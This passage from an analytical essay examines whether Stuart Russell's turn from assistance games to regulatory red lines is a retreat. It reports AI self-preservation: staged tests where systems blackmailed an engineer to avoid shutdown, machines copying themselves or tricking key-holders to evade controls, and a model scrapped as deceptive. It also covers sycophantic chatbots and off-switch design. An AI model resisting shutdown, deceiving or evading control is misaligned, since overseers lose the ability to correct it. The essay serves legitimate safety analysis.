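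But his detour problem also applies to red lines. In his game the shutdown code worked perfectly, but the machine took a route on which the code never ran. A verified gate on one network cable is just as useless if there is another cable. The specification can still be wrong, but about the machine room rather than about what Alice wants. This is an improvement, because engineers can trace cables, while nobody can inspect Alice's preferences to compare them with the prior. However, a red line gives the machine no reason to help close a gap. In an assistance game, a machine with a correct model has such a reason, because it aims to avoid doing what people would object to.

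Human irrationality also matters less. A machine can obey the copying line without inferring what people want from their behaviour, so the absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann described never arise. Human behaviour still matters at one point, because a person holds the key that approves copies. If a system tricks that person into signing, the copy is approved and the system hasn't crossed any line. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build a model of human psychology that errs only on the safe side. The crudest answer is to assume that people will do whatever the system asks. Then the proof works only if the system can't communicate with anyone who holds a key. Unless a chatbot assumes that every user is a terrorist, the weapons line requires even more knowledge of people.

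The red lines still apply when Alice's tastes change, but they don't protect her from a program that changes those tastes. A program could convert Bob to conspiracy theories, for example, without any copying, hacking or weapons. A red line against manipulation would need a definition of unacceptable influence, and Carroll and colleagues showed how hard it is to find one. The OECD post has similar trouble with "power-seeking", since a system that acquires more computing power may only be doing what its user asked.

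Dalrymple and colleagues also consider using an assistance game as the specification. A verifier would then have to show that the AI is provably beneficial to the human within the game. They warn that many of the problems with learning rewards from behaviour would return, and conclude that reward learning needs much more work before it can be a reliable source of specifications.

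## Is the turn to red lines a retreat?

Whether Russell has retreated depends on what changed. He may have given up the idea that machines should be uncertain about what people want. He may still hold that idea but promise less than he used to. Or he may have moved from designing good machines to containing the ones that companies have already built.

### Has he given up the idea?

In his 2024 talk, Russell admitted that researchers couldn't yet offer people an assistance-game machine in place of ChatGPT. The admission was about what is ready to use, and Russell did not retreat from the approach itself. He had opened the same talk by calling provably beneficial AI, with formal mathematical guarantees, the "only option", unless people would rather have no computers at all. He then explained assistance games again and said that a machine that solves one will defer to people, change only the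 parts of the world it is sure they want changed, and let them switch it off.

Russell's formal oracles better support the critic's case. A machine that only picks the next correct step in a proof needs no beliefs about anyone's preferences, so replacing assistance games with oracles would have meant abandoning the central idea. But he called oracles a complementary direction and reserved them for an emergency. If people have to choose between shutting AI down and "driving off the cliff", oracles would be a "third option" that could still provide safer cars and better medicine.

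He repeated the original claim in February 2026, when he told Handelsblatt (2026) that he and his colleagues now had initial answers to how people keep control, and a theoretical framework for building AI that provably benefits them. He was more specific that November, when he recommended AI that is never certain of its objective as the remedy for chatbots that flatter their users.

An example shows how the remedy is meant to work. Suppose Alice asks a chatbot whether her rash is harmless, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it is serious. Reassurance is worth 1 point to her now, but if the rash is serious, the delay loses her 30. Sending her to a doctor is worth 0. A chatbot trained to maximise her rating will reassure her, because she rates the answer before she finds out whether it was true. Suppose instead that the chatbot gives equal probability to her wanting only comfort and to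 her also caring about her health. Reassuring her is worth 1 in the first case and 1 − 3 = −2 in the second, or −0.5 on average. The chatbot therefore asks her what she wants, which is worth 0.5 on average because it can then reassure her in the first case and send her to a doctor in the second.

As with the hotels, this fails if the chatbot's prior rules out that she cares about her health.

Russell also went beyond the basic game, in which the machine serves whoever is playing. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he wants a machine to put humanity's interests before the individual user's when it lacks information. A machine that serves everybody has to weigh people's interests against each other, which Russell listed as an open problem in 2022, along with how to handle the preferences of evil people. In November 2026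 he was therefore still extending the program, and relying on a part of it that nobody had solved.

His research group didn't stop either. He co-wrote the partial-observability papers and the Minecraft assistant paper, which all appeared after he first asked governments for red lines in 2023, so the charge that he has given up the idea is wrong.

### Does he promise less?

The 2022 promise was that a system would have nonnegative value to the human, while the red lines are a promise that a system won't do certain things. Four imaginary machines show how the two differ.

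| What the machine does | Nonnegative value to its user? | Within the red lines? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Books hotels that Alice dislikes | No | Yes |
| Copies itself to a rented computer without permission, to find Alice better hotels | Yes | No |
| Helps a terrorist build the weapon he wants | Yes | No |

The red lines do less for Alice, because a developer could satisfy every one of them with a program that makes her worse off each time she uses it.

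In the terrorist's case, improving the two-player game would make things worse, because a machine that learned his preferences perfectly would help him more effectively. When Russell called in May 2023 for rebuilding AI on a different foundation, CNN (2023) pointed out that this wouldn't settle who gets hold of the systems. Anyone who wants to prevent such misuse needs some rule like the red lines, even if every objection to assistance games has an answer.

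The loss of a general standard is harder to defend. *Human Compatible* offered one in the theorem Russell hoped for, which would show that a machine's behaviour is worth nearly as much to people as the best behaviour possible. In 2024 he said that regulators can't demand a proof of safety because safety is too general to define and varies with context and culture. He could have asked them to demand a proof of benefit instead, using his own definition. But a regulator who did so would have to check the machine's prior against people's real preferences, and nobody knows how to do that. Russell doesn't give this reason, but the one he gives is close to it, since people in different contexts and cultures disagree about safety largely because they want different things.

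He has also become less strict in public about the evidence developers must provide. In Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he compared AI with nuclear plants in Europe, whose operators must keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million per year. He said some AI companies put the risk of human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and that engineers at leading laboratories had told him 60 or 70 per cent. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

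That figure can't be right, since even certain extinction would exceed the nuclear limit by a factor of only 10 million. A bigger problem is that a nuclear operator calculates its risk from how often parts fail, while the engineers were giving him their opinions. Still, the comparison suggests that he would accept a low probability that somebody can justify, which is a weaker requirement than a proof covering every possible input.

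Russell now promises less, but about something more useful. The theorems about assistance games describe an ideal player in a game, while the red lines apply to products that people can buy. Nobody had proved that a real machine benefits people, so he hasn't withdrawn any such proof.

### Machines that other people build

Before ChatGPT came out, Russell was already worried about other people's AI systems. Near the end of his 2022 essay, he supposed that researchers had overcome every technical obstacle and asked how they would get everyone to adopt the right design. He treated this as two problems and was fairly hopeful about one of them, agreement on standards, because one company's failure can damage a whole industry and phone makers already required apps to meet standards that a machine can check.

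He was "less sanguine" about enforcement. Somebody like Dr. Evil could "remove the safety catch" and release a badly designed system, much as criminals release malware, and the world's record against malware gave him little comfort. He mentioned two novels, *Erewhon* and *Dune*, in which people solve the problem by banning intelligent machines, and hoped for something less drastic. Chips that refuse to run unproven software are an attempt at a less drastic solution. He had already separated enforcement from the theorems, so the chips are poor evidence that he was abandoning the theorems.

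The order of steps did change. In 2022 Russell thought researchers first had to agree on design templates for provably beneficial AI, so that policymakers would know what to regulate. Red lines let governments start without an agreed design. A company may use any technology if it can show that its system stays within the red lines, and it never has to mention human preferences. This is a retreat from the earlier plan, in which regulation would have spread Russell's own design.

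He hasn't started trying to repair other people's AI systems, however. He said in New Delhi that adding safety afterwards "just absolutely doesn't work", because training language models on huge amounts of text is "intrinsically unsafe". He approaches these systems like an inspector deciding whether to let them through. This fits his 2024 complaint about researchers who wait for the alien spaceship to land and then try to make it safe.

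### Do assistance games fit deep learning?

Some critics think the program no longer fits how people build AI. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose claimed that assistance games were "now widely seen" as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning, the method of training large neural networks used to make today's chatbots. She cited Rohin Shah, a former student of Russell's, and Alex Turner, the reviewer of *Human Compatible* who had worried that too many components had to be right enough.

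A commenter checked both references. The link for Turner led to a page without the claim, and the closest thing the commenter could find was a criticism of assistance games that didn't call them irrelevant to deep learning. Shah's reviews didn't contain the claim either, and one of the papers he had reviewed combined the approach with deep reinforcement learning. Shah then joined the discussion and rejected the description of his view. But when the commenter asked Turner directly, he said that he did consider assistance games mostly irrelevant, with moderate confidence. Belrose was therefore right about Turner but not Shah, though nothing she had cited showed Turner's view, and two people would be weak support for "widely" in any case.

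Shah's position differs from the one she attributed to him. He splits the problem of building a good AI system into what the system should do and how to make it do that. Assistance games are an answer to the first question, that the system should act like an assistant, and deep learning is an answer to the second. A developer can therefore use deep learning to solve an assistance game, and Shah had co-written a paper that did so.

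He also thought that the field had moved toward Russell's view. Developers used to write reward functions by hand but now train chatbots on people's feedback, a method on which Russell's Berkeley centre did much of the early work. ChatGPT and its rivals behave like assistants, which Shah counted as a successful prediction. But he doubted that the papers on assistance games had contributed much to these changes, so the research looked less useful in hindsight. He had come to see the second question as more pressing, spent most of his time on it, and described himself as mildly against further work on assistance games.

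Shah is right that deep learning and assistance games are compatible, and the Minecraft assistant, which used a neural network to guess what the player was building, has since provided evidence for this. But the theorems apply to a machine that solves the game exactly, and so far they have not been extended to trained networks, which only approximate the solution. Nobody has shown that such a network still assigns sensible probabilities to what people want, or that it will keep asking them in situations unlike its training. The evidence that the Minecraft assistant helps people comes from a trial with sixteen participants.

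Chatbots also resemble assistants less than Shah's remark implies. Alice's chatbot reassured her about the rash because it had learned to earn good ratings, and it doesn't treat those ratings as evidence of what she wants. It is polite and helpful, but it lacks the uncertainty about her wants that gave the booking program a reason to ask.

Russell never expected to need deep learning for everything. In the 2022 essay, he predicted that over the coming decade the field would return to systems built from separate parts with clear meanings, based on logic and probability, with deep learning mainly connecting them to raw data such as images. His reasons included deep learning's need for large amounts of data and its failures in unfamiliar situations. He admitted that many colleagues disagreed. Such a shift would make proofs much easier, but four years into that decade it hasn't happened.

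In the November 2026 interview with ERR Novaator, he called large language models a huge fad and compared them with the expert systems of the mid-1980s, programs that followed rules written by specialists. He argued that if researchers had dropped neural networks during that boom, there would be no language models today. He finds it odd that developers now train what are in effect circuits, when engineers mostly stopped building circuits for calculations once they could write programs. The obstacle to training programs instead is that a small change usually breaks them, so nobody can improve a program in many small steps as they can a network. He would like researchers to look for programming languages that tolerate such changes.

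This is a sensible reason to keep funding other approaches. But neural networks eventually won because they worked, and Russell himself says assistance-game solvers aren't yet ready to compete.

### The giant birds

He answers this whole line of criticism with a story about an aviation industry that bred birds to carry passengers. In the story, breeding attracts nearly all the investment and improves the birds without anyone having to understand them.

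Russell says AI companies tell him that they can't make high-confidence statements about their systems, so any law that requires such statements will stop them, and China will take over the world. He replied that this is "not the human race's problem". In November 2026 he also disputed the part about China. Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* reports him saying that Chinese AI companies must pass government tests to get the licences they need, so China is already stricter than the United States or Europe.

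The story also works as a reply to Turner. Russell can accept that assistance games don't fit the systems companies now build and say that this is a problem with the systems. Similarly, I would not expect an engineer to drop the requirement that passengers survive just because birds can't meet it.

But the regulator in Russell's story can ground the birds because aeroplanes exist. If governments took today's language models off the market, assistance-game solvers couldn't replace them, and Russell's oracles could do so only for problems that somebody can state in mathematics. He may still be right that people should do without language models, but that is much harder to ask of people who have no adequate replacement, and his story leaves out this difficulty.

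The story also doesn't answer the earlier objections. Carey, Armstrong and Mindermann found faults in assistance games, the aeroplane in the story, and those faults remain even if the birds are dangerous.

### What he said in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to pace its progress. Russell commented on it in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. He said that merely slowing down is like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted "absolute non-negotiable preconditions" for releasing a system, and compared them to a barrier across the track that a developer passes only by demonstrating the necessary safety properties. He thought this was what Amodei was really asking for.

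InternetUA reports that a few weeks later Russell criticised Anthropic's proposal to slow down and called for compulsory certification instead. The two statements look inconsistent only if one reads Amodei's essay as a call to slow down. Russell rejected slowing down and asked for a barrier in both statements.

He does not say in either account what the safety properties are, or whether a developer must prove them or only test for them. He also told NDTV that countries need "cast-iron guarantees" that nobody can build an AI system that escapes human control. Such a guarantee would come from treaties and inspections, and people would learn nothing from it about whether the systems they do have are good for them.

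The statement that sounds most like a surrender appeared in October in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. OpenAI had decided to scrap a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Russell commented, "I think it's about time". He was approving of that decision, not judging his own research.

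In InternetUA's longer account of the interview, he called perfect alignment unattainable, but the headline leaves out "perfect". Perfect alignment was never his aim. He also called it a mistake to think that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself. This agrees with his earlier claim that the machine's uncertainty is permanent.

One of his remarks does raise a problem for his own program. He said that people want AI systems to act for their benefit, but that it is extremely difficult to express this wish as an exact mathematical objective. He meant this as a criticism of the standard model, but the designers of an assistance game also have to specify the prior and the behaviour model exactly. The objections to the program are mostly about how they could get these right.

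### Did the objections cause the change?

Russell has given several reasons for wanting red lines, and the objections to assistance games aren't among them. He cites the companies' choice of technology, the difficulty of defining safety in general, and the speed of events. He signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development. Sharma (2025) quotes him explaining that the technology was "moving very fast" while governments move slowly, so regulation needed time to catch up. Shah, the one collaborator who has explained why he moved away from assistance games, didn't cite the objections either. He moved away because he thought another problem was more urgent.

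The dates also suggest that the speed of AI progress, more than the objections, led Russell to ask for red lines. Carey's paper and Armstrong and Mindermann's were both out by 2017, but Russell didn't ask for red lines in *Human Compatible* or the 2022 essay, both of which he wrote later. He asked for them in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. The theorems about partial observability can't have prompted the request, because he and his co-authors published them a year or more later.

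His view of the time left had changed. In spring 2022 he wrote that general-purpose AI wasn't close. He quoted John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, who had guessed in 1977 that it would take between five and 500 years, and said this "remains true today". Mint reports that in November 2026 he put general-purpose AI one to four years away. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, covering the same event, reports that he attributed the range 2027 to 2030 to the heads of AI companies and said that, as an outsider, he didn't know where the leading edge was. The two ranges are the same, so Mint probably presented the companies' estimate as his. Even so, he was no longer telling audiences that it might take centuries.

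In 2022 he had also expected economic incentives to favour strict standards early on, but by 2024 he was describing "extreme reluctance" in the industry to accept any enforceable rule, and attempts during the drafting of Europe's AI Act to exempt general-purpose systems altogether.

AI systems had changed too. Russell told the Hindustan Times summit that researchers tried to build rational agents from the late 1950s until about 2020, and then "started just imitating human beings". People want to stay alive and gain power, so he expects systems trained on their words to acquire the same aims. As evidence he cited staged tests in which AI systems found compromising emails about the engineer who was due to switch them off, and blackmailed him. The tests show that systems can behave this way when researchers set up the situation, which is not enough to support Russell's conclusion that they have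 a survival instinct.

But if he is even partly right, the off-switch theorem does not apply to such a machine. The theorem covers a machine whose only aim is to serve Alice, and nobody gave the chatbot that aim. Its developers would have to build a different machine for the proof to apply, and in the meantime a government can at least refuse to let them sell the chatbot.

So speed explains why Russell turned to governments when he did, but not why he had no machine to offer them. The best evidence on that is his 2024 list of unfinished work, which includes two of the critics' three objections, human irrationality and changing preferences. He presented them as research still to do and never said that they had forced him to change course. But if his program had solved them by 2023, he would have been in a much better position to recommend an alternative to ChatGPT.

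Shutdown is the objection missing from Russell's list, and it is where his practical advice has moved furthest. In the off-switch game, the machine leaves the switch alone because it expects to do better that way. In November 2026 Russell said that a universal off switch for AI agents would be difficult to build but necessary, and that it would need a cryptographic code that a dangerous model can't work out, disable or erase by copying itself. Such a switch has to work on a machine that would rather keep running. In 2017 Carey similarly wrote that designers need a shutdown mechanism that doesn't depend on the machine's beliefs about what people want. Russell gives a different reason, that nobody can shut down a clever AI system by hand, and he hasn't said whether a machine built to his own design would also need the switch.
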